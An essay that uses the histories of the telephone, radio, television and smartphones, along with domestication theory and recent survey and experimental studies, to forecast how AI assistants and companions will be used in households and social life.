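# What the Telephone, Radio, Television and Smartphones Predict About AI Assistants in Home and Social Life

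## What is being forecast, and from which earlier technologies

Over the past century and a half, American households have adopted the telephone, radio, television, the home internet and the smartphone. About half of American adults now use the latest such technology, conversational artificial intelligence (AI). Only time can show directly whether people will use it alone or together, whether it will take the place of other people, what manners and household rules will form around it, and how many users will come to depend on it. For now, the closest thing to evidence is the decades of research by historians, sociologists and economists on how the earlier technologies affected family life and friendship.

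This forecast reasons by analogy, and AI assistants resemble each earlier technology only in part. The telephone let two people talk to each other. Radio and television brought voices into the home that could not respond to the listener. An AI assistant replies to what its user says, as a person on the telephone would, but the user is not talking to another human. The history of the telephone is therefore most relevant to habits of conversation, and the history of broadcasting to hours spent at home and attachment to figures who are not present.

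### Assistants, companions and personal agents

A chatbot is a computer program that people talk to in ordinary language, by typing or speaking, and that composes a new reply each time. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word.

An AI assistant is a general-purpose system that people ask for information, advice or help with tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most widely used. Others include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Alexa, the voice service in Amazon's Echo speakers.

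An AI companion is a system that people use mainly as a friend, partner or confidant, or that its makers designed for that role. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known apps of this kind. Replika's app-store description, quoted in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), offers a "romantic partner or mentor". People also make companions out of general assistants, so the name of the product doesn't show whether someone has a companion. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) describes users who turn ChatGPT or Claude into a companion by giving it a persona and memories and maintaining the relationship themselves.

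A personal agent is an AI assistant that acts for its user, for example by sending messages or buying things through the user's accounts. OpenAI gave ChatGPT an agent mode in July 2025, and programmers have published many free agents. Feng and colleagues inspected the code of twelve such open-source projects and found that companions and assistants shared much of their machinery: a long-term memory, a timer that wakes the program while the user is away, and the ability to send the first message. Developers of assistants used these parts to continue unfinished tasks. Developers of companions more often used them to store guesses about the user's feelings and to message users who had gone quiet, for the sake of the relationship itself. One project, Letta Code, is offered for both purposes. None of the older household technologies started contact on its own, since a telephone rang only when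 another person had dialled.

### Who uses them, and for what

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Of these, 49 percent used chatbots, and about a quarter did so every day. The most common purpose was searching for information, at 42 percent of all adults. Twenty-five percent used chatbots for fun and 20 percent for medical advice, but only 10 percent used them for emotional support or advice and 4 percent for companionship. Thirty-five percent owned a smart speaker, which a whole room can use at once.

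Records of actual conversations give a similar ranking. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to sort a sample of messages from consumer accounts by topic, so that no researcher read them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the shares as 28.8 percent practical guidance, 24.4 percent seeking information, 23.9 percent writing, and 1.9 percent relationships or personal reflection. It puts the sample at 1.1 million conversations, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts it at 1.5 million. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of the total between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The work share was still falling in December 2025, according to OpenAI data described in Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

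The 1.9 percent is a small share of a very large number of messages. Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2 percent, or more than 260 million messages a day, which implies about 2.5 billion messages a day in total and nearly 50 million about relationships or personal reflection. The categories also separate uses that people mix. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One man photographed a broken door to learn the name of a part. A parent in Singapore worked out what to ask the clinicians treating an autistic son. An American woman with several jobs, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, called her chatbot her personal trainer, her nutritionist and her advisor. Most of her requests would probably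 count as practical guidance, though the chatbot was filling roles that people might have filled.

Estimates of AI companion use vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Pew's figure is 4 percent of adults, while *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27 percent of adult internet users have social or emotional dealings with AI. That group includes people who ask for advice about a friendship or rehearse a difficult situation, as well as those who want romantic chat. A third of the group, or about 9 percent of adult internet users, regarded the AI as a friend. The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* found that 19 percent of US adults had at some time chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. Regular use is rarer, and the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* puts it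 at 10 to 15 percent of young adults who already have a human partner.

The most quoted figure for teenagers comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey report by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media. It found that 72 percent of 1,060 American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and 52 percent did so a few times a month or more. The survey defined AI companions broadly, including ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used them as companions. Robb, a psychologist who worked on the survey, lists chatting about one's day or interests among the examples that respondents saw.

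Two 2026 surveys with narrower questions found lower figures. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33 percent had used AI as a companion, 68 percent for advice and 82 percent to look things up. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. It found that 86 percent used AI of some kind and that 37 percent of those users, or about 32 percent of all the children, had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The age groups and questions differ, but a third is a more believable figure than 72 percent for the share of young people who have gone to an AI for something like company or a sympathetic listener. The share is much lower among adults.

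### How fast each technology spread

The table gives approximate dates for the United States. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or sound on request. Its count starts with the release of ChatGPT.

| Technology | Introduced | Reached half | Years taken | How the first users had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 1946, of households | About 70 | Shared: one instrument per home, often on a line in common with neighbours |
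| Radio | 1920, first commercial broadcasts | 1931, of households | About 11 | Often alone, on headphones; shared once loudspeakers became common later in the 1920s |
| Television | 1941, first commercial broadcasts | 1954, of households | About 13 | Shared: one set, in the living room |
| Smartphone | 2007, first iPhone | 2012–13, of adults | 5 to 6 | Alone, on a personal device |
| Generative AI | 2022, ChatGPT | 2026, of adults | A little over 3 | Mostly alone, through a personal account |

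These speeds depend heavily on the starting date. Television took about eight years if the count begins in 1946, when manufacturers resumed selling sets after the Second World War, and the smartphone took nearly twenty if it begins with IBM's Simon in 1994. The rows also measure different things. A family with a telephone had paid for a wire and kept paying every month, whereas an adult who "uses" a chatbot may have typed a few free questions into a phone they already owned. Some people use AI without choosing to, because Google puts AI summaries above its search results. Even so, chatbots have spread quickly whichever plausible dates are used. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) puts the share of adults using ChatGPT at 18 percent in 2023, 23 percent in 2024, 34 percent in 2025 and 44 percent in 2026, although Pew reworded its question in 2026, which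 may account for part of the rise.

Adoption can also fall. About 42 percent of American households had a telephone in 1929, but the share dropped to about a third during the Depression as families stopped paying the monthly charge. Short of subscribers, the telephone companies began to promote the telephone for socializing. Radio ownership kept rising during the same years, so families were choosing among their technologies. It is uncertain how widely chatbots will be adopted. Two-thirds of American adults who do not use one told Pew that they were unlikely to start in the next year, and lack of interest was the most common major reason they gave.

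People who start using AI assistants tend to use them more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that six months after signing up, people send 50 percent more messages a day than they did at the beginning and try twice as many kinds of task. A household's use of an assistant in its first year may therefore be a poor guide to its use in the fifth.

### How researchers measure the effects

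Loneliness is the feeling of having too little connection with others, while social isolation is having few contacts. A student in a crowded dormitory can be lonely, and someone who lives alone and sees a few friends a month can be content. A technology may change one without changing the other. For example, an evening with an AI companion could make a user feel less lonely while the number of people in their life stays the same or shrinks.

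The usual survey cannot show cause and effect. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but it could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the AI, the AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

A randomised experiment removes that doubt. Researchers assign people by chance to receive a treatment or go without it, which in a large enough group evens out other differences, such as age, temperament and number of friends. If a gap opens afterwards, the treatment very likely caused it. Researchers can run such trials with chatbots, but nobody ran one when the telephone or television arrived, so historians rely on natural experiments, in which chance or geography decides who gets a technology. From 1948 to 1952, for instance, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, stopped issuing licences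 for new television stations. Some cities therefore had television years before others, for reasons that had little to do with how sociable their inhabitants were. The comparison is still imperfect, because the cities that already had stations tended to be large.

A deactivation experiment is a randomised trial in which researchers pay existing users to stop using a technology for a randomly assigned period and measure what changes. Zhao and colleagues did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept 40 dollars a week to give up AI. They assigned 306 people to abstain for two weeks and 319, the control group, to abstain for one day, and used software to block more than thirty AI assistants. The control group abstained for a day so that both groups would follow a similar routine. This makes people less likely to drop out of one group than the other,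 or to give the answers they think the researchers want.

The experiment leaves out people who would refuse to stop for 40 dollars a week, and they may be the most dependent users. Each participant also stops alone while friends and colleagues carry on, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a whole household or town takes up a technology together.

Researchers often report such effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, and on a bell-shaped curve about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. This lets researchers compare studies that use different questionnaires. Zhao and colleagues estimated that two weeks without AI reduced loneliness slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations. If scores on a loneliness questionnaire averaged 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, that would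 be a fall of one point. Someone who had been lonelier than 50 people in a hundred would now be lonelier than 46 of them. The p-value was 0.03, which means that if abstaining made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a hundred. The estimated effect is an average, so it could reflect a one-point fall for everyone, or a ten-point fall for one person in ten and no change for the rest.

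## How households take in a new technology

Media researchers call the process by which a household takes in a new technology domestication, after the taming of wild animals. A family decides to get the technology, finds a place for it, works out what it is for and what it means to them, and fits it into a routine, changing some of their own habits to accommodate it. Deactivation experiments reveal little about this process because it happens before they begin.

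The idea grew out of research on media audiences at Brunel University in London in the late 1980s. Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley set out its standard form in a chapter of *Consuming Technologies* (1992), a collection of studies of media in the home. Haddon recalls in *Roger Silverstone's legacies* (2007) that the first project studied 20 nuclear families and that later ones studied people who worked from home, single parents and people entering retirement. These projects examined who set the rules in a household and what its members disagreed about, whereas other researchers had asked what an individual wanted from a medium.

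### The moral economy of the household

A household earns and spends in the ordinary economy, where things have prices, but at home its members judge things by their own values, which come from their upbringing, their beliefs and their relations with one another. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley call these values the moral economy of the household. A product changes its meaning as it passes from one economy to the other. The telephone is one of their examples. The same service lets a teenager build a circle of friends and a mother keep up with relatives, while somebody worries about the bill and unwelcome callers.

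Televisions, telephones and computers are both objects and media, so they raise a difficulty for households that refrigerators do not. A television is a piece of furniture that also brings programmes into the house, so a family has to decide where to put it and what may be shown on it. The chapter calls this dual role "double articulation". AI assistants also have it when they are sold as separate devices, such as Amazon's Echo speakers.

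Researchers study domestication by writing something like a biography of the object. The chapter borrows this method from the anthropologist Igor Kopytoff, whose example is a car in Africa. He would ask who raised the money for it, who borrows it and how often, which mechanic repairs it, and what becomes of the wreck. The answers would differ for the same car in a middle-class American family, and comparing them reveals as much about the two societies as about the car.

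### Diffusion and determinism

Research on the diffusion of innovations, one of two better-known approaches to new technology, counts adopters over time and compares early with late ones. Diffusion data, such as the dates when the telephone and television each reached half of American households, record that families got the technology but not what they did with it.

In the early 1990s the Dutch company Philips launched CD-i, a player for interactive discs that looked like a video recorder. Its early market research wrongly pointed to "self-developers" as the first buyers. Silverstone and Haddon's *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies* (1996) follows four early buyers. Two had given the machine away or stopped using it within six months, and all but one had bought it for their own use, so it never became a family possession. A diffusion study would have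 counted all four purchases as adoptions. Four buyers are too few to show how common such disappointments were, but they do show that buying a device does not always lead to settled use.

Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of household technology, found in 1983 that buying a washing machine more often raised a family's standards of cleanliness than sharply cut its housework, as Martens, Vanden Abeele and De Wolf (2025) recall in *Home Maintainer, Guardian or Companion?* Her finding counts against technological determinism, the view that a technology's own properties fix its social effects, whoever uses it. Domestication theory gives users a part in deciding what a product becomes, but within limits. Silverstone and Haddon list constraints on them that include the design, the advertising, the regulations, the instruction manual and the household's own established habits.

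### The four steps, with a smart speaker

The 1992 chapter divides domestication into four steps:

- Appropriation is how the household comes to acquire the technology, including the discussion beforehand. Some later writers call this first step commodification, to bring in the advertising and the hopes that surround a product before anyone buys it.
- Objectification is where the technology goes in the home, and whether people display it or hide it.
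- Incorporation is how it fits into daily routines and the household's use of time.
- Conversion is how the household presents the technology to outsiders, by showing it, lending it or talking about it.

The steps overlap, and Haddon notes that Silverstone later revised their definitions, for example by reconsidering whether imagining a product should count as a separate step.

AURA Lab's *Domestication (Domestication Theory)*, a university teaching page, takes a smart speaker through all four phases. A family buys it, puts it on the kitchen counter, uses it for the morning news, timers and dinner music, and tells friends how indispensable it has become. Real households are less orderly. For *Externalized Domestication* (2020), Brause and Blank interviewed twelve users of speakers such as the Amazon Echo and Google Home between June and August 2018. Andrew had planned to buy one or two speakers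 but bought more, because playing a podcast on several in sync let him walk between rooms without missing any of it (appropriation). Lucas put one in the bathroom to record ideas he had in the shower (objectification). Adam's household had said "good night, house" every evening for about a year to turn off the lights and amplifiers downstairs and turn on the bedroom lights (incorporation). Peter gave a speaker to a friend of about 89 who kept falling, so that she could call him for help by voice (conversion).

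Brause and Blank grouped the uses people described into "use genres", settled kinds of use that grow out of a person's practical situation. Earlier studies had identified convenience and entertainment. The interviews added six more: companionship, self-control and productivity, help with sleep, health care, peace of mind about friends and relatives, and making the home easier to use. Susan, who lived alone, talked to her speaker "to hear a voice in the house". Emily set five-minute timers to make herself concentrate and said the device kept her in check. Peter wrote a small program that recorded when he had last taken a pill. Emily also used her speaker to run a song-guessing game at a dinner party, so that nobody had to sit out as host. The makers probably hadn't planned for that use, and the theory predicts this kind of reinvention.

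The interviews also showed that when speakers connect to lamps, phones and other speakers, taking in one device changes how people use the others. The four steps don't cover this effect, which Brause and Blank call "externalization" and propose adding to the theory. Peter's gift is the clearest example. The speaker is in his friend's house, but Peter set it up and it calls his number, so both households help decide what it is for. Smart speakers can also help one person control another. After submitting their article, Brause and Blank came across a news report of a husband who used speakers and connected devices to spy on his wife remotely.

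The list of genres shows what people can do with a speaker but not how many do it. The twelve participants were volunteers, most recruited through online groups for speaker owners, and seven described themselves as technically proficient. A larger study of speaker use by Bentley and colleagues (2018), which Brause and Blank cite, found that the median household gave 4.1 commands a day, 40 percent of them for music and 17 percent for information.

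### A chatbot account has no shelf

A ChatGPT or Claude account goes through the same steps much less neatly. Appropriation barely happens, because most people can try a free version on a phone they already own without proposing a purchase or getting anyone else to agree to it. A family may never have discussed the chatbot, even if they spent weeks choosing a television.

Objectification fits chatbots worst. A chatbot account has no position in a room, and its nearest equivalents are an icon on a screen and a list of past conversations that only the account holder normally sees. According to research reviewed in *Kind of Mine, Kind of Not*, people tend to experience digital objects as intangible even though they use them through physical devices, and this can make it harder to feel that they own them. Scholars disagree about whether such things ever become valued possessions. For a household,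 the loss of visibility matters more in practice. Anyone who walks past a television can tell that it is on and who is watching, and parents could supervise children's viewing just by keeping the set in the living room. They can't place a chatbot account in a shared room in the same way. The problem eases when people use a chatbot through a speaker, which can sit somewhere visible such as the kitchen counter, and companies are building language models into voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

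Incorporation fits much better. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at a university in the north-eastern United States over an academic year. The histories contain 10,536 messages in 1,631 conversations, or about 45 conversations per student. Activity fell during spring break, the summer and the winter holidays, so use followed the academic calendar. The researchers coded a sample of the messages by hand, had a language model label the rest and checked its labels against their own. They identified five genres of use, and a single student could move between them within a semester. Students used ChatGPT to produce text, treated it as something like a person, checked and corrected its mistakes, worked through their own understanding by explaining it to the chatbot, and decided how far to trust it.

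Two of those five genres are ways of coping with the chatbot's unreliability. Over the year students learned to rephrase a question, supply missing context or start again, which Ammari and colleagues call "repair literacy". Domestication is meant to change the user as well as the technology, and these students had acquired new habits to suit the chatbot. They were a small group of volunteers from one university, so the five genres may not apply to families at home.

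Conversion, the stage when people show or discuss a technology outside the household, becomes uneven with AI. People readily tell colleagues about a useful assistant, but someone with an AI companion may keep quiet about it at home and write about it to strangers online.

Critics saw part of this problem before chatbots existed. Haddon reports that Norwegian researchers argued early on for looking beyond the home, and that the spread of the mobile phone made this necessary, because people carried it everywhere and used it with friends their families might not know. AURA Lab adds that the original model suited a stable, middle-class Western household. A personal account fits the model even less well, because it belongs to one member of the household and the others may have no part in taking it in. The theory can still describe that member's habits, but it explains much less about negotiation,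 which was its main subject.

### First test: the telephone

Telephone companies at first sold mainly to businesses. Physicians and drugstores used the telephone to take orders, and business owners had one installed at home so that others could reach them quickly. In *Gardez le contact! L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité* (1990), the sociologist Claude Fischer argues that the companies focused on business because promoters saw the telephone as the telegraph's direct descendant and assumed that people would use it in the same way, not for gossip.

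Households also had their own rules about the telephone. Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* (2016) quotes an early critic who objected to the "exchange of twaddle between foolish women", and Michèle Martin, who wrote a history of the telephone, says women were at first forbidden to use it because business came first. In 1909 a telephone company manager surveyed how customers used their lines and disapproved of the 30 percent of calls classed as "idle gossip", which averaged 7.5 minutes. That label was the manager's judgement and might well have covered a call to ask after a sick relative, so the survey is better evidence that people used the telephone to chat than that their chat was trivial. Fischer's *America Calling*, a study of three Californian communities, found that women were especially keen users and that the industry at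 first vigorously discouraged them, according to the bookseller Powell's synopsis.

Telephone companies eventually saw that they could make money from conversation. In 1911 a California firm advertised its telephone as "a Blessing to the Farmer's Wife" that would keep her from being lonesome. A 1921 Bell advertisement described families exchanging news by telephone every Thursday night, and a 1931 Bell sales manual recommended regular calls to keep up friendships when visits were impossible. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Call of the Future* also puts commercial calls first, then calls to run the household, and social calls last.

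It is less certain whether subscribers or the industry made the telephone a social tool. Fischer's article concludes that consumers alone did so, against the industry's resistance. A 1909 Bell advertisement had claimed the opposite, that the company had "created the need" for the telephone and then met it. Fischer has the better evidence that consumers led the change, since a manager was counting gossip as a nuisance while companies still promoted the telephone as a practical tool. But "alone" is probably too strong. The Californian advertisement appeared only two years after the survey, so some firms changed their approach quickly, and the Wilson Quarterly credits much of the telephone's spread to a vigorous marketing campaign. Most likely, subscribers started the habit of calling to socialize, and advertising then spread it to people who had not thought of it.

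In the theory's terms, a husband who kept his wife off the telephone was enforcing the household's moral economy. That rule gave way, women became the main users, and their use of the telephone at home changed how companies publicly described it. This supports the theory's main prediction, that users help decide what a technology is for. It also suggests that the process can take a long time, since the example of the farmer's wife comes about 35 years after Bell's invention. The process has been faster with chatbots. Within three years of ChatGPT's release, most messages to it were unrelated to work.

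The comparison between the telephone and AI companions has one serious weakness. A telephone company could raise prices, print advice on manners or complain about gossip, but it could not change what the person on the other end said. The maker of an AI companion supplies that side of the conversation and can change it at any time.

### Second test: AI products and the stories that precede them

New media usually already have some meaning when they reach the home. Silverstone and Haddon call this "pre-domestication" and find it in the design of radio sets. A Burndept receiver of 1924 displayed its wires and valves like laboratory equipment. Manufacturers later put radios into wooden cabinets that matched the other furniture. Gordon Russell's cabinets for the maker Murphy were also meant to look slightly futuristic. A third generation, in moulded Bakelite plastic, looked fully futuristic. At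 each stage, designers anticipated where the radio would stand and how its owners would want it to reflect on them.

Films played a similar role for voice assistants. Humphry and Chesher (2021), as summarized in *Beyond the Hype* (Joy, Sheehan and Ammari, 2026), trace a long line of talking machines in fiction, from the murderous computer HAL to Samantha, the operating system a man falls in love with. Amazon, Apple and Google then chose names, voices and wake-up phrases that turned a rather alarming idea into a reassuring helper, and people knew how to talk to Alexa before they first used it.

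In 2024, Joy and colleagues interviewed nine early buyers of new AI assistants to study what happens when the advertising that prepares people for a product promises too much. The products were the Rabbit R1 (a pocket device), the Humane AI Pin (worn on clothing), and two subscription services, Ohai for calendars and Docus for medical guidance. Advertisements had promised a "second self" that would learn its owner's habits and carry out tasks unaided. Rabbit's launch presentation drew more than four million views on YouTube in its first week, but the devices could not do what the videos had shown. When one buyer asked the Rabbit to play anything except the Beatles, it played the Beatles. A later YouTube video about whether the Rabbit was a scam passed six million views.

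The most satisfied buyers had stopped expecting a second self and used the device for one narrow task. An emergency-room nurse recorded conversations with patients on the Rabbit, passed the recordings to ChatGPT and got draft notes for the medical record. Another man used his Rabbit only in the car, where pressing a single button was easier than unlocking a phone. These owners domesticated the device on a small scale, dropping its advertised purpose and finding another. Moving recordings from one service to another took some skill, though, so not everybody could have done what the nurse did. All nine participants were men, and the study recruited only people who still owned a device or subscription, so it missed those who had given up entirely. Assistants have also become far more capable since 2024, so the failures of those devices are weak evidence about current ones.

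Xu and Li (2024), cited by Joy and colleagues, questioned 354 users of voice assistants twice. People who mostly gave commands were less likely to confide in the assistant or make small talk with it later, while people who already did so tended to continue. This suggests that a family's kitchen speaker will usually remain a tool rather than become a friend. However, the study covered voice assistants, which are much worse at conversation than today's chatbots.

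### Maintainer, guardian and companion

Martens and colleagues sort AI products for the home by the social role their developers promise, and compare each promise with research in households.

The home maintainer does chores. A robot vacuum cleaner is supposed to save time, but somebody has to tidy the floor before it can run. Somebody also has to install the app, update it and decide who may use it, which researchers call "digital housekeeping". This work can shift control of the heating or the front door to whoever understands the system. Cleaning standards may also rise, as they did with the washing machine. Yet Aagaard (2023) found that in many homes everyone who wanted control had it, and that some families had redistributed their chores because a gadget made a dull task more interesting to somebody.

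Some household technology acts as a guardian, such as a location app for children or sensors in an elderly parent's flat. Developers promise peace of mind, while critics fear that parents will have to monitor their children to be considered good parents. Early studies suggest that young children often like being connected to their parents like this. Among adult partners, one can use the same tools to abuse the other. The husband or father often controls the settings, and the rest of the family may not share his idea of reasonable surveillance.

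Developers hope that AI companions that talk will relieve loneliness, while the psychologist Sherry Turkle has warned that their "pretend empathy" could make real people seem too messy to bother with. Little research has been done inside homes, but it shows parents and children using voice assistants together in many households. It also shows parents using a speaker to help apply their own rules, for instance by having it time a child's activities.

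Martens and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask how households negotiate the use of AI companions, instead of determinist questions such as whether the companions will replace family members. This advice is sound for the washing machine, but taken strictly it would rule out some of the most important questions. Evidence could establish whether AI companions replace family members, at least on average, even if the answer varies between homes. The commentary draws on selected studies and does not assess how often each outcome occurs.

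### Can people domesticate something its maker keeps rewriting?

Users can shape an AI companion more directly than any telephone subscriber could shape the telephone. *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark* (Huang, Zou and Huang, 2025) analysed 2,485 posts by women in a community about human-machine love on Douban, a Chinese site resembling Reddit. The community had 9,580 members in October 2023. One woman, who found the men around her too assertive, gave her AI boyfriend a shy and gentle character. Another told hers every day that it must help whenever someone upset her. She wrote that after two weeks it had begun to ask whether anything had gone wrong that day and to offer to write a protest email.

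The companions also influenced their users. A woman who had taught her companion to ask "What do you think?" before deciding anything found herself doing the same on dates with a real person six months later. In about a tenth of the posts, women said that companions they had set up as heterosexual men had declared an attraction to men. Some users repeatedly typed "You're straight" to correct this, and several came to accept it and said that their attitude to gay people had changed. Huang and colleagues call this mutual influence two-way domestication. They argue that imagining an ideal partner should count as a separate stage of domestication, a question Silverstone had left open.

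They also describe "compromised resistance". The women used the technology to escape conventional expectations of how a girlfriend should behave, and in doing so became attached to a system whose workings they did not control. The household appears in these posts mainly as something to get away from. One woman valued her AI boyfriend because she could spend a whole day with him without worrying about gossip, and another because she did not have to face questions about marriage and children. Domestication theory was built to explain how a family takes in a technology, so it fits poorly when one member takes up a technology partly to avoid the family. The evidence is limited because women who post in such a community are probably more enthusiastic than users who do not, nobody checked whether their behaviour on real dates had changed, and most of the quoted posts were written before ChatGPT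 came out.

The companion app Replika shows the power of a technology's makers. In 2023 its developer made a series of software changes that significantly altered how it responded to users. In the best-known change, in February, companions stopped taking part in erotic role-play. The company restored the feature the next month for people who had signed up before the change. *The quasi-domestication of social chatbots*, a study of posts in a large Reddit community devoted to the app, found that users developed strategies of "re-domestication" to come to terms with the new behaviour. It describes Replika as a "quasi-domesticated object", one that users must keep finding new ways to fit into their lives.

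Households can domesticate a technology that keeps changing. Broadcasters replaced their programmes every evening, and families still fitted television into their routines. Domestication also continues after the first period of ownership. Haddon describes studies of how people's relationship to their technologies altered later, as their circumstances changed. Those changes began with the owners, whereas a company updates its software for its own business reasons, for all users at about the same time, and households have no say in it.

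How much an update matters depends on what people rely on. If a speaker still sets timers and plays music after an update, the kitchen routine survives. With a companion, people rely on its manner of speaking, its memory of them and its apparent affection, all of which an update can change. So a household can probably domesticate an AI assistant much as it did a radio, while an AI companion run by a company will stay only partly domesticated. This conclusion comes from one app and one online community, where upset users may be overrepresented. It also depends on the company controlling updates, since someone who runs an open-source companion, with its language model stored on a home computer, can decline them.

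### What the theory predicts, and why it yields no numbers

Domestication theory supports some forecasts about AI, all of them about kinds of use. People will use assistants for purposes their makers did not advertise, and the makers will then advertise the more profitable ones. People will stop using products that do not become part of their routines, however well those products sell. Families will argue over AI along existing lines, so those that already quarrel about chores or supervision should expect to quarrel about the robot vacuum or the tracking app too. Two families may also use the same assistant so differently that describing one family's use would reveal little about the other's.

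None of these forecasts is quantitative. The four steps have no units, and the 1992 chapter treats them as overlapping, so nobody can measure how far a family has incorporated a chatbot. The research method also limits quantification, because researchers study a few cases in depth, such as 20 families, twelve speaker owners or nine buyers of new gadgets. Brause and Blank learned little new from their later interviews, which is a sensible point to stop if the aim is to list the kinds of use. The interviews don't show how common each use is, and Brause and Blank left that question to surveys.

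A deeper problem is that the theory rules out very little. If one family embraces an assistant, another restricts it to homework and a third throws it out, a researcher can afterwards attribute all three outcomes to a moral economy. AURA Lab similarly argues that the framework describes rich cases better than it predicts outcomes, and that it may underplay power, gender and shortage of money within the home. To make numerical predictions, the theory would have to state in advance which kinds of household end up with which kinds of use. It might predict, for example, that families who talk to an assistant through a kitchen speaker make more rules about it than families whose members each have a private account. A survey could test that prediction. Haddon notes that several researchers have combined domestication with quantitative methods, and Silverstone thought the two could complement each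 other.

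## Will people use AI together or alone?

When people ask whether a technology is "shared", they may mean the device, the account or the attention of the people using it. A family could easily use a smart speaker in the kitchen together and chatbots separately, because the speaker answers anyone in the room, while a chatbot account is open only to people who know the password.

A shared device is a physical object that several people use, at once or in turn. Shared attention means people attend to the same thing at the same time and can talk about it. A shared account is a record that a company keeps for several people, such as a telephone number, a bill, a list of past requests or a memory of what users have told a chatbot. Someone who watches the family television alone in the afternoon uses a shared device without shared attention. A father and daughter who laugh at a chatbot's pictures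 on his phone share attention, although the phone and the account are his. Family members who have separate logins on one plan share little except the bill.

| Technology | Device | Attention | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal radio, early 1920s | Often one person's | Solitary, or several people on separate headphones | None |
| Loudspeaker radio, 1930s | The household's | Often shared | None |
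| Portable radio, from the 1950s | One person's | Mostly solitary | None |
| Television, 1950s | The household's | Shared in the evening, often solitary by day | None |
| Household telephone | The household's | One caller at a time | The household's |
| Smartphone | One person's, except where money is short | Mostly solitary | One person's |
| Smart speaker | The household's | Often shared | Usually one member's |
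| Chatbot | One person's phone or computer | Mostly solitary | One person's, often with a memory |

### Radio: headphones, loudspeaker, pocket

In the early 1920s, most American radio listeners were boys and men who sat up at night with headphones on. Douglas's *Early Radio* describes them moving a thin wire around a lump of crystal to find a station. People with more money had sets with five dials and had to adjust each one precisely.

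Families could also listen on headphones. A 1925 photograph in German History Intersections' *Radio* shows relatives having coffee in a garden around a crystal set, each wearing headphones. They heard the broadcast together but could not keep up a conversation about it. The electrophone, which carried operas and church services by telephone to wealthy homes around 1900, had worked in much the same way. Wall and Webber's *Personal listening pleasures* calls this arrangement "communal privacy", because listening becomes private when everyone else is doing it too.

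Loudspeakers let people hear a programme and discuss it at the same time. They had replaced headphones in Britain by 1939, according to The Spectator's review of Beaty Rubens's book *Listen In*. Moores, who studied people's memories of early radio, traces its change in the home from "unruly guest" to "good companion". Direct evidence of how families listened is scarce because the BBC did no audience research in its early days. After appointing a head of listener research in 1936, it commissioned Hilda Jennings and Winifred Gill to survey a working-class district of Bristol. Two of Gill's notebooks, which record what residents told her, turned up in the Bodleian Library, according to the University of Oxford's *Listening to the Listeners*.

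Television then took radio's place in the living room, and radio moved to the car, the other rooms of the house and the pocket. According to Wall and Webber, nearly 40 percent of American cars had a radio in 1946, and 60 percent did in 1963. The first transistor radio, the Regency TR-1 of 1954, weighed half a pound, according to DPLA's online exhibition *Entertainment to go*. With an earphone, a small radio gave its owner "a completely personal listening experience", in the words of The Henry Ford's museum page *Portable Music*. Broadcasters came to treat the evening as the time when young people listened to the radio away from their parents, who were watching television.

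### Television and the telephone

*Make Room for TV* (Spigel, 1992) reports that nearly two-thirds of American homes had television by 1955 and almost 90 percent by 1960, when the average person watched about five hours a day. Before a family bought a set, its children often watched at other people's houses. Spigel quotes a Californian mother whose son was always doing this, so his parents bought a set "just to keep him home". After that, the family shared a television at home instead of relying on other households' sets.

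In a 1954 national survey, 85 percent of respondents kept their television in the living room. Home magazines presented it as a new hearth, and some readers rearranged their homes around it. One woman wrote to a magazine columnist asking if anybody would swap a picture or two for "a perfectly good piano" that no longer fit in the room.

From about 1952, advertisers increasingly showed family members watching television alone or in small groups. The critic Goodman Ace, who preferred one programme while his wife liked another at the same hour, advised readers in 1953 to buy two 12-inch sets instead of a 24-inch one. A 1955 General Electric advertisement for a portable set showed a father watching football in the living room while mother and daughter watched a cooking show in the kitchen. *Popular Science* recommended earphones for the children. The manufacturer DuMont offered the Duoscope,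 which never caught on. It housed two receivers in one cabinet and superimposed their pictures, so that two people wearing polarised glasses could watch different programmes side by side.

Spigel read four leading home magazines in full for 1948 to 1955, and she warns that such material does not directly reflect how people responded to television. Most readers lived in houses of four or five rooms and probably ignored the advice about special viewing rooms. But the advertisements show that companies expected families to want separate viewing within a few years of buying their first set, when most could not yet have it. Second sets, many of them in bedrooms, became common in later decades.

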